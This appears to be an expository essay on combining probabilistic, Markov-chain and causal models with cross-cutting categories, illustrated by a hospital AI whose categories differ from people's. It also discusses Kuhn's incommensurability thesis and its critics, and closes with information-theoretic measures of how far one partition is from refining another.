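Any six probabilities that give the right totals make a valid joint distribution. The probability of "suffering and still" is 1/3 if all the still patients are suffering, 0 if they are all comfortable, and can take any value in between. Since a third of patients are still, the chance that a still patient is suffering could be anything from 0 to 100%. It is 50% in the shared system, but we can't work this out from the two models alone.

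Knowing that "dead" equals "no pulse" does not narrow the range for "suffering and still", because the totals alone already limit it to between 0 and 1/3 of patients. Knowing which combinations never occur helps more. If agitated patients are never comfortable, they are all suffering, so at most 1/6 of patients can be suffering and still. If active patients are never suffering, they are all comfortable. At most 1/6 of patients can then be comfortable and still, so at least 1/6 must be suffering and still. If both facts hold, the share is exactly 1/6. The hospital could therefore work out the share without counting how often any combination occurs, as long as it knew that no agitated patients are comfortable and no active patients are suffering.

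### Assuming independence

Two distributions have a joint exactly when they give the same probabilities to the variables they share, as Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, show in a more general setting. To build one, we draw an outcome from the first distribution, and then draw from the second among the outcomes that match it on the shared variables. For a human category h and an AI category a that both imply the same value w of "living or dead", this gives

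P(h, a) = P(h) P(a) / P(w).

If h and a imply different values of w, their joint probability is zero. This joint distribution has the highest entropy of all the possible ones. It assumes that comfort and movement are independent among the living.

In the hospital, the formula gives "suffering and still" a probability of (1/3 × 1/3) / (2/3) = 1/6, which happens to be right. But it also gives 1/12 each to patients who are comfortable but agitated and patients who are suffering but active. Neither kind exists in the shared system, yet together they make up a quarter of the living patients in the joint model. Half of the agitated patients in that model are comfortable, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that agitation is not a sign of suffering.

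This joint distribution has an entropy of 2.585 bits, compared with 2.252 bits for the true one. The difference is the third of a bit of information that the AI's category gives about living patients' comfort, all of which is lost by assuming independence.

The joint is unique only if, for each value of the shared variable, at least one model has a single category left. This condition holds for dead patients but not for living ones. It always holds in the milder kind of cross-cutting, as with the AI that split "comfortable" in two but grouped the suffering with the dead. The shared variable there is whether a patient is comfortable, which both that AI and people can tell. People have one category for comfortable patients and the AI has one for all the others, so the models can be joined in only one way. Once any two categories really cross, as "still" and "suffering" do, there are infinitely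 many ways to join the models.

### Three models that agree in pairs

With three or more models, there may be no joint distribution that fits them all. *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory* (2024) gives an example with three variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, whose pairwise distributions agree on the variables they share but cannot all come from one joint distribution.

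Suppose three hospital studies each record a different two of three yes/no facts about patients: whether they are in pain, whether they are moving, and whether they have had the paralysing drug. In every study, each fact is true of half the patients, so any two studies agree on how common their shared fact is. But within each study, the two facts always have opposite answers. A patient in pain is not moving (first study), a patient who is not moving has had the drug (second), and a patient who has had the drug is not in pain (third). No patient can fit all three studies, because three yes/no answers cannot all differ from one another.

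For any one patient, at most two of the three pairs of answers can differ, so the three rates of disagreement can add up to no more than 200%. Three studies that each found opposite answers in 60% of patients could all describe the same population, but three that each found 70% could not. In that case, either the studies covered different patients or at least one of them is wrong.

The Soviet mathematician Vorob'ev worked out which collections of models are safe from this problem. According to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), he stated the theorem in 1959 and proved it in 1962. To apply it, we list the variables that each model covers and then repeat two steps:

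1. Cross out any variable that appears in only one model.
2. Delete any model whose remaining variables all appear in some other model.

If everything disappears, the collection is called acyclic, and distributions that agree on their overlaps always have a joint distribution. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) describes the same condition in reverse, building the collection by adding one variable at a time to a single model. The first two hospital studies pass the test. "Pain" appears only in the first study, so we cross it out. That leaves "movement", which the second study also covers, so we delete the first study and can then delete the rest. With all three studies, every fact appears in two studies and no study contains another, so we can't cross out any fact or delete any study.

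The condition works because we can order the models in an acyclic collection so that everything a new model shares with the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier model. We can then add the models one by one with the formula for two distributions. For every collection that is not acyclic, Atserias and Kolaitis construct distributions that agree on all overlaps but have no joint distribution. They also report that four database researchers published the corresponding theorem for tables of data in 1983, apparently unaware of Vorob'ev's work.

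Since the test uses only the lists of variables, a hospital could apply it before collecting any data. One human model and one AI model always pass, but an AI's model combined with those of several specialists might fail. Passing also does not make the joint distribution unique.

### Joining two models that make predictions

World models also have to predict what happens next. A Markov chain is a process in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Suppose the human model and the AI's model are both Markov chains, and both can be simplified to the same two-state chain, with states "living" and "dead". Can we join them into one Markov chain that keeps both sets of predictions?

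Pachl and Sánchez Terraf's theorem already covers the case in which both simplifications are lumpable. *Coupling Markov Chains with a Common Image Chain* (Crane, Holroyd and Russell, April 2026) proves it under a weaker condition. The two simplified processes need to be the same Markov chain only when the models begin from their given starting probabilities. There is then a Markov chain on pairs of states, one from each model, that reproduces both models exactly and in which the two states always have the same simplified description.

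The construction begins with the same kind of formula as before. To move from the pair (a, b) to the pair (a′, b′), where the simplified state moves from c to c′, we calculate

R = P(a → a′) P(b → b′) / P(c → c′).

Suppose every living patient has a 10% chance of dying in the next hour. In people's model, a comfortable patient has a 30% chance of suffering an hour later, and in the AI's model, a still patient has a 40% chance of being active an hour later. In the joined model, a still, comfortable patient has a 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 13% chance of being both suffering and active an hour later. The chance that the patient is dead in both models is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 10%, as it should be.

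If at least one of the simplifications is lumpable, these numbers add up to 1 for every pair and the construction is finished. Otherwise, some pairs can be dead ends. In one example from Crane and colleagues, two chains each have states 0, 1 and 2, and the simplified description records only whether the state is 0. The first chain always goes from 2 to 0, and the second always goes from 1 to 2. If the first chain is in 2 and the second is in 1, their simplified descriptions cannot match after the next step, because only the first chain will be in 0.

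Crane and colleagues solve this by giving each pair a weight, φ. For a given number of steps, we add up the products of R along every matching path from that pair. φ is the limit of this total as the number of steps grows, so a dead end gets a weight of zero. The final probability of a move is R multiplied by the weight of the new pair and divided by the weight of the old one. In the example, both chains start in 0, where the weight is 1:

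| Next pair | R | φ of next pair | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| (1, 2) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| (2, 1) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1/3 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

The joint chain now avoids the dead end and still reproduces each model's predictions. The first chain moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the second moves to 1 a third of the time and to 2 otherwise.

The same method joins any number of chains that share one simplified chain, but other ways of joining them are possible. This method makes the models independent of each other once the whole history of the simplified chain is known. Crane and colleagues also consider two copies of a random walk along a line that must always be equally far from zero. The copies could move identically, or they could choose their sides of zero independently each time they leave it. Both arrangements reproduce each walk exactly.

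### Two bats and a listener

The theorem can fail if the simplified process is not a Markov chain. Crane and colleagues show this with an example based on a puzzle about a caver whose lamp has gone out, and who hears a bat whenever it flies past. There are two caves, each with four chambers in a row. The caver sits in chamber 2 of the first cave or chamber 1 of the second:

| Bat's chamber | First cave (caver in 2) | Second cave (caver in 1) |
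|---|---|---|
| 1 | to 2 | to 2 |
| 2 | to 1 (1/3) or 3 (2/3) | to 1 or 3 (1/2 each) |
| 3 | to 2 (1/4) or 4 (3/4) | to 2 or 4 (1/2 each) |
| 4 | to 3 | to 3 |

The times between visits have the same probabilities in both caves. The bat returns after two moves half the time, after four moves an eighth of the time, and so on, so the caver cannot tell from the sounds which cave it is. But the sounds are not a Markov chain. On the third move after a visit, the caver hears nothing, and the chance of hearing the bat on the fourth is 3/8. If the second move was also silent, the chance is only 1/4.

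Suppose we want one Markov chain that describes a bat in each cave, with both cavers always hearing their bats at the same moments. When the first bat is in chamber 3 and the second is in chamber 2, and both have just left their cavers, the first bat must go on to chamber 4 with probability 3/4 to match the first cave.

But the bats can also reach this pair of chambers from deeper in the caves, and then the probability has to be 1/2. This makes up for other occasions when the second bat is in chamber 4, from which it can't reach its caver on the next move. The first bat then has to stay away from its own caver as well, so it always goes to chamber 4.

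A Markov chain must use the same probability in both situations, because the bats are in the same chambers. The calculation by Crane and colleagues makes the conflict explicit: one requirement gives 3/4 and another gives 9/14. (They print 11/14, but this is an arithmetic slip that does not affect the contradiction.)

A joint process does exist, but someone joining the two models would have to add a further distinction for where the bats came from, much as the joint drug model needed the state of the ordering system. Real hospitals could easily have this problem. If patients in pain die sooner than comfortable ones, those who have survived for a long time are less likely to be in pain. "Living" then no longer determines the chance of death, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

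### What one causal model rules out in another

So far, joining two models has told us nothing new about either of them. With causal models it sometimes does. Gresele and colleagues consider a patient, Alice, who took a treatment and wonders whether she would have recovered without it. A randomized trial cannot answer this, because it measures only averages. There are four types of patient:

| Type | If untreated | If treated |
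|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | ill | ill |
| Always recovers | well | well |
| Helped by the treatment | ill | well |
| Harmed by the treatment | well | ill |

Suppose half the treated patients in the trial recover, and so do half the untreated patients. Perhaps the treatment affects nobody, and half the patients would recover with or without it and the other half wouldn't. Or perhaps it affects everybody, helping half of them and harming the other half. The trial would give the same results in both cases.

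Suppose a second study records recovery and a gene variant, but not the treatment. In it, 60% of patients carry the variant, half of all patients recover, and nobody without the variant recovers. The 40% without it must therefore be "never recovers" patients, whatever treatment they get. The trial's results imply that the "never recovers" and "always recovers" types are equally common, so at least 40% of patients always recover. That leaves at most 20% whose outcome depends on the treatment, whereas the trial alone allowed up to 100%.

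In general, if a share θ of patients carry the variant, the outcome can depend on the treatment for at most a share 2θ − 1 of all patients. At θ = 50%, the variant determines recovery and the treatment has no effect on anyone. The second study contains no information about the treatment, yet it rules out most of the explanations that fitted the trial. Gresele and colleagues describe this as a way to test causal models by measuring more variables instead of collecting more data on the same ones.

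Each model can restrict the other. A version of the first model and a version of the second may each be possible on their own but incompatible, so if further evidence settled one model, the range for the other could shrink again. In 1,000 simulated cases with random probabilities, merging two models narrowed the possibilities at least 30% of the time, occasionally by more than half. In many of the other cases, it narrowed them little or not at all.

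Merging can rule out versions of a model in which the cause affects many individuals, but Gresele and colleagues prove that, in this setting, it never rules out the version in which the cause affects as few individuals as the data allow. The method also assumes that we already know which variables cause which. The basic version further assumes that the two causes are independent and that nothing unmeasured influences more than one variable. The calculation also grows very quickly, from 16 types of patient with two yes/no causes to more than four billion with five.

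### Overlaps at different levels of detail

Gresele's two studies record recovery in the same way. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) deals with models that describe the parts they share at different levels of detail. In its example, one model of a forest relates human hunting, berry bushes, deer and squirrels, and another relates wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The aim is a single model of humans, predators, deer and squirrels.

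They connect each detailed model to the coarse one with what they call an embedding. It assigns each relevant detailed variable to a coarse variable and gives a rule for calculating the coarse value. For example, the number of deer is the number of red deer plus the number of fallow deer. The causal links and common causes among the coarse variables must also correspond to those among the detailed ones. An abstraction in the earlier sense has to account for every variable of the simpler model, but an embedding doesn't have to. The second forest model, which contains no humans, can therefore embed in a model that includes them.

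An embedding, like an abstraction, is consistent if predicting and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then predicting. The multi-resolution marginal problem is to find every coarse model that is consistent with all the detailed ones. The main theorem is that a coarse model solves this problem if every detailed model has a consistent embedding in it that uses all the detailed model's variables. This follows almost directly from the definitions. Embeddings are useful in practice because they turn the problem into an ordinary marginal problem, in which every model uses the same variables.

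The ordinary difficulty with uniqueness then returns. Schooltink and Zennaro give an example in which consistent embeddings leave the joint probabilities open. They conjecture that the answer would be unique if at least one embedding constrained every causal link in the coarse model. Gresele's set-up seems to be a counterexample. Suppose two independent causes are each present half the time:

| Causes present | Chance of recovery, version 1 | Chance of recovery, version 2 |
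|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 30% |
| Only the first | 50% | 40% |
| Only the second | 50% | 40% |
| Both | 80% | 90% |

In both versions, recovery averages 35% without the first cause and 65% with it, and the same is true of the second cause. Studying each cause separately would cover both causal links but would not show which version is correct. The conjecture could be true only if "constrained" means something stricter than appearing in one of the models.

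Schooltink and Zennaro also tested using embeddings to merge data. They simulated a forest, drew 2,000 samples for one model and 4,000 for the other, and translated both datasets into the coarse variables. They estimated how the numbers of deer and squirrels vary together, and measured the error by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The error was 0.34 with the first dataset alone, 0.77 with the second alone and 0.22 with the two combined.

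The merged data did best, but the larger dataset did much worse than the smaller one, even though both came from the same simulated forest. Sample size alone cannot explain that, and the paper gives no other explanation, so the size of the improvement means little. The paper also uses the merged data to estimate how humans and predators vary together, which neither dataset records, by filling in missing values from the most similar samples. The data do not determine this relationship, so the result depends partly on how the gaps are filled.

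The method helps most when one model differs from the other only in describing the overlap in more detail, as with the two species of deer. People's category "suffering" and the hospital AI's category "still" aren't related in this way. The only coarse variable that both models can supply is whether the patient is alive.

### When experts' causal models are compatible

The problem is easier if, for every variable that two models share, one of them already contains everything the other does. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, build their method on this idea. They have in mind a policymaker who consults several experts and no longer has access to the data behind their opinions. Two models are fully compatible if, for each shared variable C that at least one of them explains, one model dominates the other. In the strictest version, this means three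 things:

1. C's direct causes in the less detailed model are also its nearest causes in the more detailed one, once we ignore variables that the less detailed model lacks.
2. In the more detailed model, every outside influence on C passes through those causes.
3. If someone fixes all the other shared variables, both models give the same value for C.

The merged model takes the equation for each variable from whichever model dominates. In one example, the first expert believes that arrest policy affects domestic violence, and that violence leads to calls to the police, which lead to arrests. The second expert believes that violence leads directly to arrests, and that arrests affect later violence through formal and informal sanctions. If the two experts' equations agree, the first model dominates for arrests because it includes the calls. The merged model can then be used to trace the effect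 of arrest policy on later violence, which neither expert could do alone.

In another example, one expert believes that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields, while another believes that it causes famine directly and does not affect yields. Neither model dominates, so the policymaker cannot merge them. Alrajeh and colleagues suggest merging the compatible parts and giving each remaining possibility a probability that reflects how reliable the experts are.

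For fully compatible models, they prove that the merged model contains no causal loops, does not depend on the order of the models, and preserves every conclusion that either expert could draw about their own variables. It is also unique, unlike the joint models in Gresele's problem. These results hold because the definition of compatibility excludes the difficult cases. For example, when one expert studies the treatment and another studies the gene variant, neither model contains all the known causes of recovery, so neither dominates.

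A weaker definition, partial compatibility, allows some of these cases. Two models of radicalization in prisons, one for Pennsylvania and one for Texas, give different causes for disorder. The merged model includes all six causes, but its equation for disorder covers only cases in which one prison's causes have their usual values. In other cases, the model may give no answer. This seems better than a made-up answer, like the one the independence formula gave for the hospital patients. A follow-up paper, *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020), proposes another definition of compatibility for experts who disagree about the causes of a shared variable because they focus on different things.

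Alrajeh and colleagues assume that experts who use the same variable mean the same thing by it and give it the same possible values. People and a trained AI would have to establish this before merging their models. Even then, two compatible models can give a misleading result.

Suppose people's model contains pain and the paralysing drug, and the AI's contains the drug and thrashing. In the AI's model, a patient thrashes when the drug is absent and an unexplained background factor, which is in fact pain, is present. The two models share only the drug and agree about it, so they are compatible. Their merged model contains pain, the drug and thrashing, but no causal link from pain to thrashing. A nurse who used it to predict a painkiller's effect on a thrashing patient would wrongly conclude that the thrashing will continue. The compatibility test cannot catch this mistake, because neither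 original model contains both pain and thrashing.

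## Whether theories with cross-cutting kinds can be translated

Scientists sometimes use the same word for different things, unlike the experts Alrajeh and colleagues have in mind. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn studied such cases for much of his career. He eventually argued that two theories cannot be fully translated into each other if their categories cut across each other. Critics have shown that one premise of his argument is false, but part of his conclusion holds without it.

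### From paradigms to kind terms

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn called successive scientific traditions "incommensurable", meaning that they have no common measure. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, identifies three differences between traditions that the term covered at first. Scientists on the two sides of a revolution disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving them. They use some of the same words with different meanings. They also see different things when they look at the same scene, and Kuhn wrote that they work in different worlds. Many readers took him to mean that scientists have no rational way to choose between theories.

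Kuhn rejected that reading and spent three decades narrowing the idea. He pointed out that the word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet we can compare the two lengths as precisely as we like. In the 1970s he recast incommensurability as a problem of translation, and by 1983 he had limited it to small groups of terms that scientists define through one another. For example, some eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Chemists today still use most of the vocabulary of that period, but explaining "phlogiston" requires old senses of "principle" and "element" that they no longer use.

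Sankey finds a gap in the middle stage of this work, when Kuhn sometimes inferred directly from a change of meaning that a theory couldn't be translated. If two words have swapped meanings, a translator can swap them back, and a translator who lacks a word can often use a phrase. Kuhn needed a reason why no phrase would work, and he looked for one in kind terms, the words for the categories that a theory uses in its laws and explanations.

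### The ban on overlapping kinds

In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) states that two kind terms may share members only if one kind contains the other, as a genus contains its species. He calls this the no-overlap principle. For example, no dog is also a cat. If people meet a creature that seems to belong to two separate kinds, they have to redesign part of the classification, not just add a category. Zoologists did this for the platypus, which lays eggs and produces milk.

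His argument against translation can be set out in four steps:

1. To translate a statement about a foreign kind, we need an expression in our own language that covers the same things and works as a kind term.
2. If the foreign kind overlaps one of ours and neither contains the other, none of our kind terms covers the same things.
3. Adding a new term for the foreign kind would break the no-overlap principle.
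4. We therefore cannot make the statement unless we replace some of our own kinds.

Kuhn takes an example from the linguist John Lyons, the sentence "the cat sat on the mat". French speakers divide floor coverings differently, into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and so on. Whenever the English sentence is true, some French sentence describes the same scene, but no single French sentence fits all those scenes and no others. A longer phrase such as "a *tapis* or a *paillasson* or a *carpette*" does not help, because a *tapis* can also be a large carpet, which nobody would call a mat. Likewise, no combination of the hospital AI's categories picked out exactly the patients who were suffering.

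The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains why Kuhn thought kinds should not overlap. People learn a kind term together with expectations about how its members behave. Something that belonged to two overlapping kinds would fall under two sets of laws, which could give conflicting predictions about it.

### Hacking's three cases

Ian Hacking developed the argument in a 1993 essay, *Working in a New World*. He defines a taxonomy as a set of kinds with one most general kind at the top, to which all the others are related as kinds of it. He also assumes that scientific kinds form such trees, so that two kinds in a tree are either nested or separate. Khalidi reports that Hacking then distinguishes three ways in which the kinds of two taxonomies can be related. The two lists of primates provide an example of each:

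| Relation | Primate example | Hacking's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds coincide | Hominidae in 1993 and 2005 | Translation is possible |
| One taxonomy subdivides a lowest kind of the other | *Microcebus murinus* in 1993, three species in 2005 | No translation, because no expression in the new taxonomy names a scientific kind with the old meaning |
| The kinds overlap | Cebidae in 1993 and 2005 | No translation |

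The verdict on subdivision seems too strict. A zoologist can translate the 1993 name as "any of these three species of mouse lemur", which covers the same known animals even though it doesn't name a species. Hacking's verdict assumes that a lowest kind has no scientific subdivisions. McDonough (2003) notes in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name* that Hacking later admitted he could not make clear, nontrivial sense of this condition.

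Hacking also saw a problem with the ban on overlap. Arsenic is a poisonous mineral and hemlock is a poisonous plant, so "poison" overlaps both "mineral" and "vegetable", yet toxicology causes no difficulty for people who study minerals or plants. His solution would apply the ban only to what John Stuart Mill called "real kinds", which have an inexhaustible number of features to discover beyond those that first defined them. He thought arsenic was a real kind but poison was not, because poisons have little in common except that they can kill people who swallow them.

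### Parasites and insects

Khalidi replies that parasites are a real kind too. Parasitologists have found that particular triggers start a parasite's change from its infective stage to its parasitic stage, and that other triggers start each later change inside the host. Nobody could have worked this out from the definition of "parasite". Yet the kind overlaps with "insect", since fleas belong to both.

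He gives several other examples. The stages larva, pupa and adult cut across insect species. Solid, liquid and gas cut across the chemical elements, and acid and base cut across organic and inorganic compounds. Scientists use all of these categories without having to choose between them.

Khalidi explains this by the different interests that classifications serve. Zoologists group animals by descent, while parasitologists group them by how they live with other organisms now. Two classifications become rivals when they serve roughly the same interest. This may also explain why medical categories replaced so many folk categories of disease, since doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. Folk categories of plants and animals have more often survived alongside scientific ones. But a classification is still bad if its categories don't predict and explain things, whatever interest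 it serves.

Khalidi accepts that cross-cutting classifications cannot be translated into each other, but he denies that this makes them rivals, just as genetics and cosmology are not rivals because one cannot be translated into the other. So he rejects the ban on overlap but keeps Kuhn's conclusion about translation.

A defender of Kuhn might answer that zoology and parasitology are separate theories, and that kinds never overlap within a single theory. Khalidi finds this weaker claim plausible at first sight, but warns that it is too easy to protect, because the defender can respond to any overlap by declaring that the two kinds belong to different theories.

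### Metals and a patchwork of kinds

McDonough's main example makes that defence much harder because it comes from a single standard table, the periodic table. Chemists divide the elements into metals, semimetals and nonmetals, and also into families, which are the table's columns. The nitrogen family includes nitrogen (a nonmetal), arsenic (a semimetal) and bismuth (a metal). The metals and the nitrogen family therefore both include bismuth, but only the metals include iron and only the nitrogen family includes nitrogen.

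Chemists even use both sets of kinds in the same generalization. McDonough quotes a textbook passage saying that nonmetallic behaviour increases from the oxygen family to the halogens, the next column of the periodic table. Metals and halogens also count as real kinds if anything does, so Mill's notion doesn't save the ban. McDonough doubts that anyone could know that a kind has inexhaustibly many properties. And if chemists learned everything about strong electrolytes (substances that split completely into ions in solution), they would hardly stop treating them as a scientific kind.

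He proposes a patchwork of overlapping kinds instead of a tree. A kind is scientific because it helps guide a programme of research, along with the programme's laws, values and standard examples. Chemists use the words "water" and "coffee", but only "water" has this role in chemistry. To understand a programme, one must grasp its kinds but need not believe they are the best available. For example, a historian can master the phlogiston chemists' system without accepting it.

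McDonough keeps more of Kuhn's view than Khalidi does. He drops the ban on overlap within a taxonomy but keeps a ban on overlap between taxonomies, as a test of whether rival systems are compatible. The test has to be limited to rival systems, because zoology and parasitology would otherwise count as incompatible. But once overlap is allowed within a taxonomy, the third step of Kuhn's argument fails, and we need some other reason why a foreign kind can't be added. McDonough does not discuss this problem.

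His own account of the difficulty does not depend on translation. He compares scientists who change theories to card players who change games. Players can lay down a run of three cards in one suit in Panguingue, a form of rummy, but not in Canasta. An experienced Panguingue player who takes up Canasta may save cards for a run, a mistake that a beginner would not make. But the same player already knows most of what Canasta requires, just as a student of Galileo's physics has a head start in learning Descartes's.

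We could repair Kuhn's principle by applying it only within a contrast set, his term for a group of terms that people learn by contrasting them with one another, such as "solid", "liquid" and "gas". Dogs still could not be cats, but parasites could be insects and metals could belong to the nitrogen family. The repaired principle is hard to dispute, because it amounts to little more than the claim that the blocks of a partition do not overlap. But it no longer supports the argument against translation, because we could add a foreign contrast set as a second partition without changing our own.

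### Learning both vocabularies

The philosopher Donald Davidson also objected that Kuhn explains in modern English what earlier scientists meant, so their terms seem translatable. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, gives two replies. Kuhn's claim covers only some of a theory's special vocabulary, not a whole language. And a person can understand a term without being able to translate it, as people do when they learn a second language by using it.

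Kuhn makes the second point himself when he says that historians become "bilinguals, not translators". They learn the old kinds from examples, much as students once did. They then have to remember which vocabulary they are using, because the same sentence can express a different claim in each, and good evidence for one claim may be no evidence for the other.

Kuhn was still working on this when he died in 1996. *Last Writings* contains what he had written of his last book, five chapters and part of a sixth out of a planned nine. Its *Editor's Introduction* (Mladenović, 2022) reports that he had turned to experiments in developmental psychology. He took them to show that infants are born with flexible capacities for sorting things into kinds, and he thought the same capacities let adults learn new systems of kinds. He had also retreated considerably from the "different worlds" of 1962, concluding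 that scientists living through a revolution can always understand their opponents because they share so much training and practice. On this view, the large breaks appear only when a historian compares theories from distant periods.

The drafts also raise a problem for the no-overlap principle. Kuhn separated terms that belong to a hierarchy, such as "swan", from what he called singletons, such as "mass" and "force". A singleton has no contrast set, and students learn it together with a law. For example, nobody can learn what Newton meant by "force" without learning that force equals mass times acceleration. According to Mladenović, Kuhn regarded singletons as the main source of incommensurability in mature science, but in some of his notes he seems to doubt that the no-overlap principle applies to all of them. So the principle may not cover the cases he considered most important.

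Other critics question the evidence. In *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, Mizrahi argues that a change in what a word refers to does not make two vocabularies incompatible. Zoologists use "kid" for a young goat and most people use it for a child, without conflict. This example is weak, because the two uses are unrelated, whereas rival theories classify the same things. His phlogiston example is better. Metals often get heavier when they burn, which was awkward for chemists who thought that burning metals lost phlogiston. Mizrahi suggests that they could have said that a metal loses phlogiston but gains oxygen, so that the new concept supplemented the old one.

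Mizrahi also describes a case in which an old concept came back. The ancient physician Galen held that small passages connect the arteries and veins. William Harvey, who argued in the seventeenth century that blood circulates, looked for such passages and could not find them. After Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi saw them through a microscope in the lungs of frogs. But nobody had to reclassify anything, so we can learn little from the episode about kinds that cross. Mizrahi uses it only to show that a few favourable episodes can't support a general theory of scientific change, and he is right about that. Kuhn's argument could still be correct where kinds do cross, however rarely that happens.

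### What the common refinement can express

If two theories sort exactly the same individuals, we can distinguish what each theory can express alone from what someone who knows both can express.

We can describe a foreign kind exactly using only our own kinds if and only if it is a combination of whole kinds of ours. This follows from the definition of a partition, so it doesn't depend on a ban on overlapping kinds. Kuhn is therefore right that some statements can't be made in the other theory's terms. Khalidi and McDonough's examples don't affect this point.

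If we have both sets of kinds, we can always form their common refinement, which groups things together exactly when both theories do, and describe every kind in either theory as a combination of these groups. This requires a bilingual who can apply both vocabularies to new cases, since a list of known members would not tell us how to classify the next one.

McDonough illustrates incompatible systems with the letters A to E. One system has the kinds A, B and CD, the other has AB, C and D, and both leave E unsorted. All six kinds fit into one tree, as the no-overlap principle requires, because AB contains A and B, and CD contains C and D. McDonough is therefore wrong to say that pooling them would break the hierarchy. This is the milder form of cross-cutting, in which any two categories are either nested or separate.

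The systems AB / CD and A / BC / D do clash, because AB and BC share B and neither contains the other. Their common refinement is A / B / C / D, and neither system had B or C as a kind. In McDonough's example, by contrast, every block of the common refinement was already a kind in at least one of the systems.

The same holds for any two partitions. If two kinds cross, the part they share is smaller than either, so it is a new class. If none cross, any two kinds that share a member are nested, and the part they share is the smaller of the two. The no-overlap principle therefore fails exactly when joining two classifications creates classes that neither had. Kuhn identified a real difference between classifications, but he gave no good reason to think we can't add the new classes.

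### Whether the new classes have laws

A class we can describe may still be useless in science. Whether it is useful depends partly on the kind of laws the two theories contain.

When kinds overlap, laws without exceptions still apply to things that belong to both kinds, as long as both sets of laws are true. If all insects have six legs as adults and all parasites depend on a host, then an adult flea, which is both an insect and a parasite, has six legs and depends on a host. If the laws contradict each other, as "planets circle the Earth" and "planets circle the Sun" do for Mars, we have to give up at least one, because they can't both be true. But we can keep a name for the old class and go on describing its members.

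Laws that hold only for a proportion of cases do not carry over. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with one diagnosis, 80 of whom recover, and 100 with another, 20 of whom recover. If 20 patients have both diagnoses, their recovery rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, because they could be the 20 who don't recover in the first group or the 20 who do recover in the second. Doctors would have to study patients with both diagnoses separately, as they did for colorectal cancers with the BRAF mutation. The joint model of the two drugs failed to predict for a similar reason.

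Some new classes will have no laws beyond those they inherit. "Female carnivorous mammals" describes many animals, but biologists may have little to say about them that doesn't already follow from their being female, carnivorous or mammals. Kuhn's claim is most convincing when he applies it to this loss of laws. A description can pick out the members of an old kind and still not support the predictions and explanations that the kind supported. This conclusion is weaker than untranslatability, and whether it holds in a particular case is a matter for research. The patients whom people call "suffering" and the hospital AI calls "still" also form a new class, and this one is useful because stopping the paralysing drug makes those patients thrash.

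### When theories disagree about what exists

Everything so far assumes that both theories sort the same individuals. If they do not, there is no single set on which to form a common refinement.

Khalidi notes that geneticists divide a chromosome into genes, while a microbiologist may find no such neat division in it. The same stretch of DNA can belong to two genes, so genes do not partition a chromosome. We can often avoid this problem by classifying the states of a whole system instead of the objects in it. For example, we can sort cells by which genes are active, and sort the same cells by their chemical composition. Both are partitions of the possible states of a cell, so they have a common refinement. List relates the sciences in the same way.

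Phlogiston is harder to translate because it doesn't exist. If we sort materials by how much phlogiston they really contain, the old chemists' distinctions disappear, because every material contains none. We could instead treat "loses phlogiston" as their name for combining with oxygen. Mizrahi cites Philip Kitcher's similar argument that "dephlogisticated air" referred to samples of oxygen. This translation preserves many of the old observations but not the old explanation of burning. The shared system contains the oxygen, but it doesn't determine which translation we should use.

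"Mass" is a more useful test because Kuhn used it in 1962 and later counted it among the singletons. In Einstein's physics, two quantities could be called mass. An object's rest mass stays the same as it speeds up, while its relativistic mass grows. A 1-kilogram object moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms, the same as a 1.25-kilogram object at rest. Each quantity therefore groups states that the other separates, and their common refinement records both rest mass and speed.

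A physicist who refines Newton's "mass" into rest mass and relativistic mass can state everything that Einstein's theory implies about either quantity, but neither behaves entirely as Newton's mass should. Newton's mass doesn't depend on speed, and multiplying it by velocity gives momentum. Rest mass has only the first property, and relativistic mass has only the second. At the speed of an airliner, the two quantities differ by less than one part in a trillion, so an engineer can translate Newton's "mass" as either. At 60% of the speed of light, the engineer has to choose, and either choice gives up one of the two properties.

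## Measuring how far two models are from refinement

Newton's "mass" translates almost perfectly into Einstein's terms at low speeds, but badly at high ones. The definition of refinement doesn't capture this difference, because a partition either refines another or it doesn't. To compare real models, we need to know how far one is from refining the other. We can measure this in several ways, and which of two AI models is closer to people's can depend on the measure we use.

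### Merging and splitting, in bits

The simplest measure is the pair of conditional entropies. For the hospital, these were 0.333 bits of uncertainty about the human category given the AI's, and 0.667 bits about the AI's category given the human one. The first number measures how much the AI merges things that people separate, and the second measures how much it splits things that people group together. Refinement makes one of them zero, so the smaller of the two is a natural measure of distance from refinement.

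The smaller number does not show which model is finer, though. For an AI that distinguished only the living from the dead, that number would be zero because people's partition refines the AI's, but the AI could not represent suffering. Anyone who wants an AI to keep human distinctions should look at the uncertainty about the human category, even when it is the larger number.

Adding the two numbers gives the variation of information, which is zero only when the partitions are identical. In the hospital example, it is 1 bit. Meilă showed in *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information* (2003) that it is a metric, so it is the same in both directions and going through a third partition never shortens the distance.

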